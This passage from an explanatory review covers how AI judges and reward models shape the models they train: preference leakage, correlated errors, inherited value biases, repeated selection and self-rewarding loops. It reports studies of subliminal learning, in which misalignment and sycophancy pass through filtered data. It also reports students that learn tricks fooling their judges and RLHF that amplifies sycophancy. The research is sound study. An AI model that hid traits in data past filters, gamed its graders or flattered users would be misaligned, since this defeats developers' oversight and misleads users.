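Leakage was almost as strong after an extra generation of training. Li and colleagues had one Mistral student write the training data for a second, then had the original models judge the second student. The leakage score was 19.3% when the first student answered the same prompts it had trained on and 22.3% when it answered new ones, compared with 23.6% for students trained directly on the original models' outputs. Leakage was weaker when the judges were relatives of the original models, with a score of 8.9% for GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.8% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

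Students also picked up much less from a model's judgments than from the text it wrote. When the related models only chose between pairs of answers and the students trained on those choices with DPO, the score was 5.2%. By this measure, a dataset like UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the labels but few of the answers, is less exposed to this bias than one where GPT-4 wrote the answers.

Replacing some of a related model's data with human-written answers reduced leakage roughly in proportion to the share replaced, but Li and colleagues found no share of the related model's data small enough to be harmless.

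Math questions showed the least leakage, while writing and programming showed more. Li and colleagues class programming as subjective because a task can have many acceptable solutions. The verdict depends mostly on correctness when a question has only one right answer, but when several answers would do, it can depend on tone and layout, which the student copied. When another model rewrote the answers to change their style but keep their content, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralizing the formatting had nearly the same effect. The judges favored their own students' answers even though they could not identify them much better than chance. A small text classifier, however, could tell which of the three models had trained a student 82.4% of the time.

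Judges do not always favor related models. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a test of an AI dental hygiene coach, compared scores for two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from IBM's Granite family. Neither the Qwen judge nor the Granite judge favored its relative.

### Whether another company's judge makes different mistakes

There is no reason to expect an unrelated judge to favor a student's inherited style, but it may still make the same factual errors as the student. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on a multiple-choice leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even from different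 companies. A judge that makes the same error as the student will mark the student's wrong answer correct. Models acting as judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

Recent models have not become more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 comparisons from RewardBench, a benchmark with a known better answer in each pair. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges,

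n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 carry about as much independent information as 1.4 judges.

Using judges from different companies did not make their errors less correlated in this study. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models, and adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models are much less accurate, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right less often than that of the GPT, Claude and Grok trio (91.5% against 93.3%). Hossain and colleagues don't identify the cause of the correlation. Mistakes in the benchmark's answer key could account for some of it,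 because good judges all appear to be wrong when a pair is mislabeled, and such pairs make up a larger share of an accurate judge's few errors.

Other tasks show similar overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Measured against the majority verdict of 100 people, the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among people. Some evidence favors switching families. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, so a judge from a new family added more than a new prompt for an old one. Switching families therefore helps against self-preference and leakage, but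 it protects much less against mistakes that most good models make.

Even an unrelated judge may favor a student that resembles it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers on other tests were more similar to their own. Leaving the judge's own model off a leaderboard therefore doesn't make the leaderboard neutral.

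### How a loop certifies its own progress

Suppose a developer trains a student model on a judge's scores, then uses the same judge to measure the improvement. The measured gain includes any real improvement plus any shift toward the judge's preferences, and the score doesn't separate them. If the developer uses the highest-scoring version to produce the next round's data, both carry over. Scores can then rise each round even when most of the gain is closer agreement with the judge.

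The clearest demonstration comes from search engines, where a language model overrated results it had helped to rank. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), Dietz, Zendel and colleagues reordered the results of systems entered in a 2024 search competition using Umbrela, a tool that judges relevance with a language model. Human assessors agreed that the reordering improved the results, but Umbrela's scores greatly exaggerated the improvement. Twelve reordered systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela and between 0.68 and 0.72 with human assessors. Umbrela also became worse at telling the systems apart. Its scores and the assessors' differed on which of two systems was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate before reordering.

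Evidence from language models is thinner and points both ways. In *Autorubric* (2026), a student trained with rewards from a Gemini model gained 0.039 when the same model evaluated it and 0.023 when a GPT model did. The GPT model graded freshly written answers, though, so chance differences between the answers may explain part of the gap. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports the opposite result. Improving an agent's prompt with one company's judges produced a gain of 0.069 by those judges' scores and 0.129 by Claude Opus 4.8's, on just 12 tasks. The original judges were more lenient than Claude, but leniency doesn't inflate a gain if it raises the before and after scores equally.

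The obvious precaution is to use one judge for training and an unrelated one for evaluation. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) applied this to a ranking task and found a problem that a single judge could have hidden. A large ranking model trained on one judge's labels scored 0.577 under the other judge, while a simpler model trained on the large model's output scored 0.771. The paper attributes the gap to the large model learning the first judge's quirks, which the simpler model couldn't reproduce. It also acknowledges that separating the judges doesn't remove whatever they both absorbed in pre-training. A second judge also may not catch a student model that has learned to game the first. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a small Llama student learned tricks that worked on much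 stronger judges, including GPT-4.1.

Li and colleagues also tried to correct a related judge. They collected human-labeled comparisons involving students of GPT models and measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favored these students than wrongly rejected them. The difference was 17.8 percentage points, and 18.3 when they warned GPT-4 against favoritism. Adjusting GPT-4's verdicts based on its past errors on similar examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points, but this required human labels for those examples.

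## Biases that pass from judge to student without visible trace

Most of the biases described so far can be detected in the data. Anyone can count the extra lists in UltraFeedback's preferred answers, and a small text classifier could identify which model had trained a student. But a judge can also pass on a trait that is not evident in any of its labels or mentioned in any of the answers. Someone could read every pair, agree with every label and still not detect the trait.

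Biases can pass unnoticed from judge to student in two ways. A reward model starts out as a language model, so it has biases before it is trained on any labels. A judge's choices can also follow a pattern that means nothing to a human reader but still changes the student.

### Values a reward model has before training

Developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model, making it output a score instead of the next word, and training it on preference labels. Whatever the model absorbed in pre-training stays unless the labels counteract it.

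Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such leanings in ten leading open reward models, some based on Meta's Llama models and the rest on Google's Gemma. They built on a method that scores every token in a model's vocabulary as a complete answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and then ranks the tokens. In earlier work with this method, a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

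To measure the difference, the team used a dictionary from psychology that sorts words into agency (individual goals, as in "success" or "ability") and communion (relationships, as in "family" or "friendship"). They scored these words as answers to 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as the best thing than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The effect sizes were moderate, at 0.40–0.43 standard deviations. Among all tokens, the ten highest-scoring included an average of five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models, which rated both love and freedom highly.

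The underlying language models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words, even before any instruction training. Christian and colleagues also used the algebra behind DPO, which gives, for any two language models, the reward that would turn the first into the second. Under the reward that would turn a Gemma 2 model into a Llama 3 model, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings they tried. The models had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with size.

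The ten reward models differed in more than their base models, so the team trained its own from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed from the start of training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. In runs on different amounts of data, removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, far more than UltraFeedback Binarized contains. A Qwen-based reward model, which leaned toward communion even more than Gemma's, still differed from the others after 100,000 pairs. Two published reward models, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method deliberately preserves the base model's language abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

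If two models trained on the same labels differ, the labels can't be the cause. Replacing a model judge with people would therefore not remove the problem, because their labels would still go into a reward model that was already biased. Human labels can correct that bias only if there are enough of them and they happen to be relevant to it.

The study compared models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether Llama's leaning or Gemma's is closer to what people value. One-word answers are also a narrow test, and the team didn't train any students on these reward models. But the formula for the ideal student suggests that if the student and the reward model both start from Llama, the starting probabilities and the reward would both favor agency, and the KL penalty would hold the student close to a model with the same leaning.

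### Subliminal learning

A trait can also pass through the training data without appearing in it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. They instructed a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After discarding anything that wasn't a properly formatted list, they trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the lists. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterward.

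Misalignment passed to students in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which is known to make models misbehave broadly, and had it write number lists. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers to harmless questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. Training on worked solutions to school math problems had a similar effect (about 8%), even after the researchers removed solutions with wrong answers or any sign of bad intent.

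Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that accounts for part of this. In simplified form, suppose that teacher and student start with the same parameters and that the teacher acquires its trait through a small change Δ. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the output responds to each parameter. A training step that moves the student's output toward the teacher's changes the student's parameters by a multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and Δ is a multiple of

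|JΔ|² ≥ 0

Imitating the teacher on any input therefore moves the student in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. The argument fails if student and teacher start from different parameters, because J then differs between them. This fits the experiments, in which traits passed reliably only between copies of the same base model. The one exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point.

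### Traits carried by a judge's choices

The theorem is about a student that imitates a teacher's text. A judge gives the student no text to imitate, only preference labels, and a label carries a single bit, which seems to leave little room for a hidden trait. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait could still pass through the labels, using two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B as student and judge. The student, with no special instructions, wrote five continuations of each list of numbers. The judge calculated how much the probability of each continuation increased when its instructions changed from only calling it a helpful assistant to telling it to love cats. The continuation with the largest increase became the chosen answer, and the one with the smallest became the rejected answer.

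The researchers trained one student on these labels and another with the labels reversed. In the first round of DPO, both students trained on identical lists of numbers, so only the labels can explain a difference between them. The researchers then gave both students multiple-choice questions about favorite animals. The student with the original labels gave "cat" a higher probability than the other student did on 82% of the questions. The figure was 96% for lions and 52% for pandas, where 50% would mean no effect.

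In a second round, each student wrote new lists, and the judge labeled them. The table shows how much more the student with the original labels favored the judge's animal, on the study's scale.

| Judge's animal | Fine-tuning, round 1 | Fine-tuning, round 2 | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.2 | 1.9 | 13.3 | 8.2 |
| Lion | 2.3 | 3.7 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Panda | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

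The paper's abstract says that traits strengthen over repeated rounds, but they did so only under supervised fine-tuning on the chosen lists. Under DPO, the effect weakened for all three animals. Even under fine-tuning, the growth for cats came entirely from the student with reversed labels moving further away from cats.

The judge in this experiment was also unlike a real one, because subtracting the neutral score removes nearly everything except the judge's preference for cats. No developer would want to do that. When Magistrali and colleagues instead asked the judge to pick one of two lists, the results were weak and inconsistent. On every question, the student trained on the judge's picks favored cats less than the student trained on reversed labels did. A judge fine-tuned to prefer the animal restored the expected effect for lions and pandas, but not for cats.

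### The same effect in reinforcement learning

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) dropped the neutral comparison and used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The student writes several answers to each prompt (eight in this study), and training favors those that score above the group's average. The students, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was a copy of the student's base model, given a favorite animal through either instructions or fine-tuning. It scored each list by the log of the probability that it would have written the list itself. Kim and Choi then compared students whose judges had different favorites, such as elephants and tigers.

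The experiment covered 48 combinations of student, list type, judge type and animal pair. Two were excluded because the student wrote too few valid lists. In 17 of the other 46, the student's preference moved toward its judge's animal, at a false-discovery rate of 5%, which means about one in twenty such findings should be a false alarm. An 18th combination narrowly missed this threshold.

The shifts were very small. The odds of one animal's name over the other's typically differed between the two students by a factor of 1.07, and the largest difference was a factor of about 1.18. Kim and Choi measured these odds inside fixed answer templates. In the 12 settings where the students could answer freely, no change in the animals they named was statistically reliable after correcting for the number of tests.

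The effect is small, but it comes from the judge's favorite animal. In two settings, Kim and Choi trained both students on the average of the two judges' scores, which canceled the difference between the judges. The students changed about as much overall as before, but the transfer disappeared.

They explain the transfer by approximating what a single training step does to the student's preference:

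change in preference ≈ η × sum of (A × k) over the student's answers

Here η is the size of the step, A is an answer's score relative to its group, and k is how much the preference grows when that answer becomes more likely. The trait passes only if the judge's bias raises the scores of answers with a positive k. With invented words, part of the link came from spelling, because judges gave higher scores to words that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, mentioning an animal in the judge's instructions made it favor larger or smaller numbers. This bias had little to do with the attitude it was told to have toward the animal, and much of it remained when "You love" was changed to "You hate".

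This account also explains why the choice of judge matters. A Qwen judge's favorite animal affected how it scored a Llama student's lists, but it raised the scores of different lists, which had little connection to the student's own preferences. Kim and Choi found no reliable transfer in any setting with a judge from the other family. They also found none in 16 tests with 8-billion-parameter judges, even though half of these judges came from the student's own family. The cross-family comparison used eight pairs of runs per setting, while some of the main experiments used up to 28, so it could have missed effects this small. But across all settings, transfer was clearly stronger when the judge was the student's own model.

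Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. At the end of training, 6 of 12 settings showed a reliable shift, but in two of those six the student moved away from what its judge favored. A judge that favored harshness made a Qwen student more likely to describe itself as harsh. But the shifts in the choices implied by the students' probabilities never exceeded one percentage point.

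### From number lists to production training

It is unclear how often subliminal learning happens under ordinary conditions. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on instead of the model's own weights. When they trained students on numbers generated by a teacher, the effect first grew and then shrank as the add-on got larger, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. With one size of add-on, a student whose teacher had a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13% when the prompt was empty. The rate before training was 9%.

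This is a good reason to doubt that the effect is common, but the paper's title overstates the result. Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning in a small image classifier that didn't use LoRA. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) produced it by training only the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers, even in models that had shown no effect under the usual method. Nief and colleagues also studied students that imitate text, so their result doesn't directly show what a judge's scores can pass on.

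Hu and colleagues also show that traits can sometimes pass between models that are not closely related. They filtered Tulu 2.5, a collection of real preference data, keeping only pairs whose labels agreed with a trait prompt. Training on these pairs made students sycophantic or misaligned, even when the student was a different model from the one that selected the pairs. Ordinary answers have meanings that different models share, which may give a trait more ways to pass between them than number lists do. But Hu and colleagues deliberately selected for harmful traits, which a developer filtering data for quality would not normally do.

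The toy experiments also differ from production training in what the judge scores. One list of random numbers is about as good as another, so a judge's quirks can decide which one wins. Real answers differ in accuracy and usefulness, which should account for most of the score. This makes hidden transfer less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the GRPO experiments, 96–99.6% of the judges' effect was common to both judges, but the remainder still shifted some students. Those runs lasted only 80 steps, and nobody has measured what happens over a full production run or many generations.

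These experiments suggest that the risk is greatest when the judge is nearly identical to the student but has a trait the student lacks. A judge fine-tuned from the student's base model poses this risk, because fine-tuning can add a trait while keeping the two models similar. The risk is lower when a single network both writes and grades, as in DeepSeek-V4, because the judge then has few traits the student lacks, other than those its grading instructions bring out.

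Using a judge from another model family would probably reduce this kind of transfer, but it does little about the factual errors that most good models share. It also would not solve the problem of inherited values, because a developer who replaces a Llama-based reward model with a Gemma-based one gets Gemma's leanings instead. Correcting those leanings may take more preference data than many open datasets contain.

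## Repeated selection under a fixed standard

Many of the biases described so far are small after a single round of training. The simplest way to see how repetition affects them is to freeze the judge and keep retraining the model on the outputs the judge prefers. The loop is then not circular, so anything that goes wrong comes from the judge's initial flaws or from repetition itself.

### How selection changes a model

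Curation means picking preferred outputs from several candidates and training the next model on the picks. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out its long-run effect in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. One of their examples is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four images for each request and lets the user pick one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only enlarged images, so a model trained on it learns from users' choices without access to the images they passed over.

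In their analysis, the current model produces K candidates, and the judge picks one with a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the candidate's reward. This extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two answers to K. The next model then learns to reproduce the picks exactly. When K is very large, the probability of an output x changes in each generation according to

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × exp(r(x)) / Mₜ

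where Mₜ is the average of exp(r) over the current model's outputs. A very large pool contains each output about as often as the model produces it, and the judge's choice weights each one by exp(r). Dividing by Mₜ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Outputs that beat the average become more common, and the rest become rarer.

After t generations, the model has gone through this multiplication t times, so pₜ(x) is proportional to

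p₀(x) × exp(t × r(x))

This is the formula for the ideal student in reward training with a KL penalty, p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β), with β equal to 1/t. Ten generations of selection therefore give the same result as one round of reward training with β at 0.1, and each further generation weakens the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. On that reading, a second generation counts the same evidence twice, so the model acts as if the case for the preferred output had become stronger, even though the judge has learned nothing new.

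The update also explains why the reward keeps rising. Averaging exp(r) over the new model's outputs gives

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ + Vₜ / Mₜ

where Vₜ is the variance of exp(r), a measure of how much the current outputs differ in reward. The average rises as long as they differ at all. But it can't rise past the best output that the starting model could produce, so the gains must shrink to nothing, and the variance must shrink with them. In the end only the outputs with the highest reward survive, in the same proportions to one another as at the start. An output that the starting model never produces stays at zero, however highly the judge would rate it.

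Ferbach and colleagues prove that the reward also reaches its maximum, and its variance vanishes, with as few as two candidates. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add that a mix of outputs is stable only if they all have exactly the same reward, because even a slight advantage compounds.

### A judge that prefers one style 55% of the time

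Suppose people are indifferent between two writing styles, A and B, but the judge prefers A 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. The starting model uses each style half the time. With many candidates, each generation multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.2), or about 1.22.

| Generation | Share of style A, many candidates | Share of style A, two candidates |
|---|---|---|
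| 1 | 55% | 52.5% |
| 5 | 73% | 62% |
| 10 | 88% | 73% |
| 20 | 98% | 89% |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 98% |

With two candidates, both have the same style half the time at first, so the judge's taste doesn't affect those picks. A's share, s, grows by 0.1 × s × (1 − s) per generation, about half the full pace. For small reward gaps, K candidates give (K − 1)/K of the full pace, so Midjourney's four images give three-quarters of it. A eventually wins with any number of candidates from two up, and it wins sooner with more.

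A smaller error takes longer to have the same effect. A judge that prefers A only 51% of the time needs about 55 generations to bring A to 90%, more than a developer is likely to run. Reinforcement learning can produce the same shift in fewer generations. If β is 0.1 and the KL penalty measures distance from the latest model rather than the original, each generation shifts the model as much as ten generations of simple selection. The 51:49 judge then brings A past 90% in the sixth generation, and the 55:45 judge brings it to 98% in the second.

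### Errors in the standard

The loop moves the model toward whatever the judge rewards, including things the developer never meant to reward. Ferbach and colleagues demonstrated this with CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each of ten generations, their model produced 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 selected from them. When the reward depended on a classifier's estimated probability that an image showed an airplane, the model collapsed to generating airplanes. This was an extreme test, because in a direct comparison, an image the classifier was certain showed an airplane would beat one it was certain did not by odds of about 150 to 1.

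Their second experiment is closer to a mistake a developer might make. The reward was the classifier's confidence in the class it considered most likely, regardless of which class that was. But the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the shares of the ten classes grew increasingly unequal. A developer who filtered for clear, recognizable images in this way would also change what the images showed. OpenAI's goblin verbal tic similarly came from a reward for a playful tone. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too.

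A fixed judge can also improve a model if the judge has information the model lacks. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied judges that only accept or reject outputs. They prove, for the simple case of linear regression, that repeated retraining makes the model converge to the judge's best estimate, whether or not that estimate is correct. A stricter judge gets the model to the same estimate sooner. Filtering removes random errors early on, so even a slightly biased judge helps at first. Later the judge's bias dominates, and the improvement stalls or reverses.

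Yi and colleagues also tested this on handwritten digits. An image model that started with 500 real examples improved over 40 rounds until it came close to a model trained on all 60,000 (21.2 against 17.6 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better). The judge was trained on the 60,000 real images, and its accept-or-reject decisions passed on some of what it had learned. With judges trained on fewer images, the image model stopped improving early or even got worse.

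Some errors may be deliberate. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that recruits people to make misleading choices on a rival's platform. Honest users' average reward still rises if the misleading choices correlate positively with honest users' preferences. If the correlation is negative, the reward may oscillate or stay below its maximum, and adding real data is not enough to prevent this. In the two-style example, if honest users choose A 55% of the time and saboteurs choose B 90% of the time, saboteurs need to be only 11% of the choosers to cancel the honest preference.

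### Lost variety under a correct standard

Now suppose the 55:45 judge is right, and 55% of people do prefer style A. The arithmetic stays the same, so after 20 generations 98% of the outputs are in style A, and the 45% of people who prefer B rarely get it. This happens because the Bradley–Terry formula reduces a divided population to a single small reward gap, which repeated selection compounds.

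Closer agreement about what is good does not stop repeated selection from narrowing a model's outputs. In *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025), a model's owner selects which outputs to release, and the public then selects among them by sharing or upvoting. If the two have the same favorites, the outputs collapse onto those favorites exponentially fast. If their favorites only partly overlap, only the shared ones survive.

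Falahati and colleagues conclude that if the owner and the public have no favorites in common, the owner's favorites win and the public only chooses among them. This result depends on how the two selections enter training. If both fed into every new generation through the update above, their rewards would add up, and the winner could be a compromise that neither side ranks first. That would be fairer to the public, but it would still leave little variety.

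### From biased labels to sycophancy

Sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false belief, shows how an error in human labels gets into the standard and then grows. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition for a fixed reward. If a starting model agrees with a user's false belief with probability p, ideal reward training changes that probability by

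p × (1 − p) × (M_agree − M_correct) / M

where M_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over the model's agreeing answers, M_correct is the average over its correcting answers, and M is the average over all of them. The model becomes more sycophantic if M_agree is larger. A model that almost never agrees with the false belief has little for training to amplify, since p × (1 − p) is then close to zero.

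When β is large, which keeps the model close to its starting point, whether the model becomes more or less sycophantic depends only on whether agreeing or correcting answers have the higher average reward. When β is smaller, the exponential gives more weight to extreme scores, and a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can outweigh a higher average for the correcting ones. Because t generations are equivalent to setting β to 1/t, a loop could make a model less sycophantic for several generations but more sycophantic in the end.

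The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues show that it depends on the average log-odds with which labelers prefer the agreeing answer, not on how often they prefer it. Suppose labelers favor agreement 55 to 45 in nine such comparisons and favor the correction 99 to 1 in the tenth. The log-odds are 0.2 in each of the nine and −4.6 in the tenth, so the average is negative and the reward favors correction. A few cases in which labelers firmly reject a false claim can therefore offset many in which they slightly favor agreement.

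To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or a challenge to a first answer, such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score for about 30–40% of prompts.

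The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. They had sorted the prompts using answers from a different model, so the reward's leaning on a prompt predicted the effect of selection even for answers they had not used to measure it. But the experiment tested stronger selection within a single round, not training over several generations.

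Shapira and colleagues suggest that their results support replacing human labels with rules or model feedback. That would help only if the replacement didn't also favor agreement, as the machine-made labels used for Olmo 3 apparently did. The researchers also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that would prevent amplification but have not yet tested it. Applying the penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, which would be another fixed standard whose errors training could exploit.

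An update to ChatGPT shows that a model's behavior can depend heavily on the mix of rewards used in training. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using, among other changes, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought that fresher data and changes to memory might also have contributed.

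### Where the assumptions fail

The mathematics of curation assumes that every new model reproduces the selected outputs exactly. Two answers with equal rewards then keep their relative shares forever. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty doesn't guarantee even this. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that under idealized training the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate

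p₁ × a₁ − p₂ × a₂

where p is an outcome's probability and a is the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. If two answers are equally good and both beat the average, the more common one gets the larger push, and its lead grows. The push weakens as worse answers disappear, because neither good answer then beats the average by much. This collapse should therefore be slower than one that a difference in reward causes. In a test with four equally good solutions, a standard method still concentrated on one of them.

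A KL penalty that ties the model to its original version can preserve diversity but lower accuracy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that output diversity declined continuously without the penalty, and that using the penalty to preserve some diversity lowered training accuracy. The loss in performance varies by task. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a small Qwen model with a strong penalty kept nearly all of its diversity on one task and found a correct solution within eight tries 83% of the time. On a math task, the same penalty cut this success rate to 21%, compared with 82% for a method that rehearsed earlier correct solutions.

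The penalty also can't add variety that the starting model lacked. If all correct answers earn the same reward, the ideal student keeps them in their original proportions, so a correct answer that was rare relative to the others remains so. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that under common settings, including equal rewards and weak penalties, the actual target of training is a concentrated set of answers.

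Changing the prompts between generations can slow the compounding of a judge's error if the error is limited to one kind of question. It does little against a preference for lists or a confident tone, because such a preference applies to almost any question.

The basic loop also takes in no outside data. Adding enough reference data at every generation can keep the loop from converging on a single winner, but some outside data may be the output of other models. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analyze two models that train on each other's outputs. Selecting outputs for one model's users changes what the other model learns, which in turn affects the first model. More human curation can then weaken the first model's alignment with its own users' preferences, which can't happen when a model trains only on its own outputs.

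The reward in the basic loop scores one output at a time, so the hundredth answer in style A earns as much as the first. People often take earlier choices into account. Someone choosing a fourth illustration for a book, for example, may want one that doesn't look like the other three. Sinha and colleagues encourage variety by dividing each reward by how often its outcome appears, which should make each outcome's share of the outputs proportional to its reward. In their test, this recovered all four solutions. The method requires a rule for when two outputs count as the same outcome, which is easy for positions on a grid but hard for essays.

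## Retraining the judge and the model together

When the judge is frozen, a developer can work out where repeated selection will end, because the judge rewards the same things in every generation. The outcome is harder to predict when the developer also retrains the judge, because each generation's standard then depends partly on the previous generation. The judge's error can shrink, stay the same or grow before the next student model learns from it.

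The outcome also depends on which model each new student starts from. Suppose again that people are indifferent between two writing styles and that the first judge prefers style A 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. If each student continues from the previous one, the gaps from all generations add up, as they did under the frozen judge. If each student restarts from the original model, which uses both styles equally, only the latest judge's gap counts. The table shows style A's share after ten generations, with many candidates for each prompt.

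| Judge's reward gap in each new generation | Students continue from the previous model | Students restart from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | 60% | 50% |
| Stays the same | 88% | 55% |
| Grows by a tenth | 96% | 62% |

A trait decays if it gets weaker from one generation to the next, persists if it stays about as strong, and amplifies if it gets stronger. The judge's bias and the model's trait can behave differently. In the first row, the judge's bias decays to almost nothing, but when each student starts from the previous one, the students keep using style A 60% of the time because nothing in training reverses the shift.

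### Self-rewarding training

The best-known early attempt to improve a model and its judge together used one network for both. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, began with Meta's Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model had written the grading examples, but the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers as people had. Each round then went as follows:

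1. A fixed Llama 2 chat model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer out of 5 three times, and the researchers average the grades.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest grades form a preference pair, unless they tie, and DPO trains the current model on these pairs.

The trained model then writes and grades the answers for the next round. Yuan and colleagues trained on 3,964 pairs in the first round and 6,942 in the second. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%.

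The model's grading also moved slightly closer to people's. It agreed with people about which of two answers was better 78.7% of the time before the loop began and 81.7% after the second round. The seed examples of grading had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, so the human rankings contributed far more than the loop did.

Other results are less encouraging. The average answer became more than twice as long, which may have led GPT-4 to favor it. A blind comparison on 50 prompts also favored the later models, but the annotators were the researchers. Accuracy on a set of school math problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes existing self-rewarding methods as performing poorly on mathematics. The grading instructions also gave a point to answers "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", and the training loop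 included no way to check that preference. Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary and expected the gains to level off.

### Gains and plateaus over more rounds

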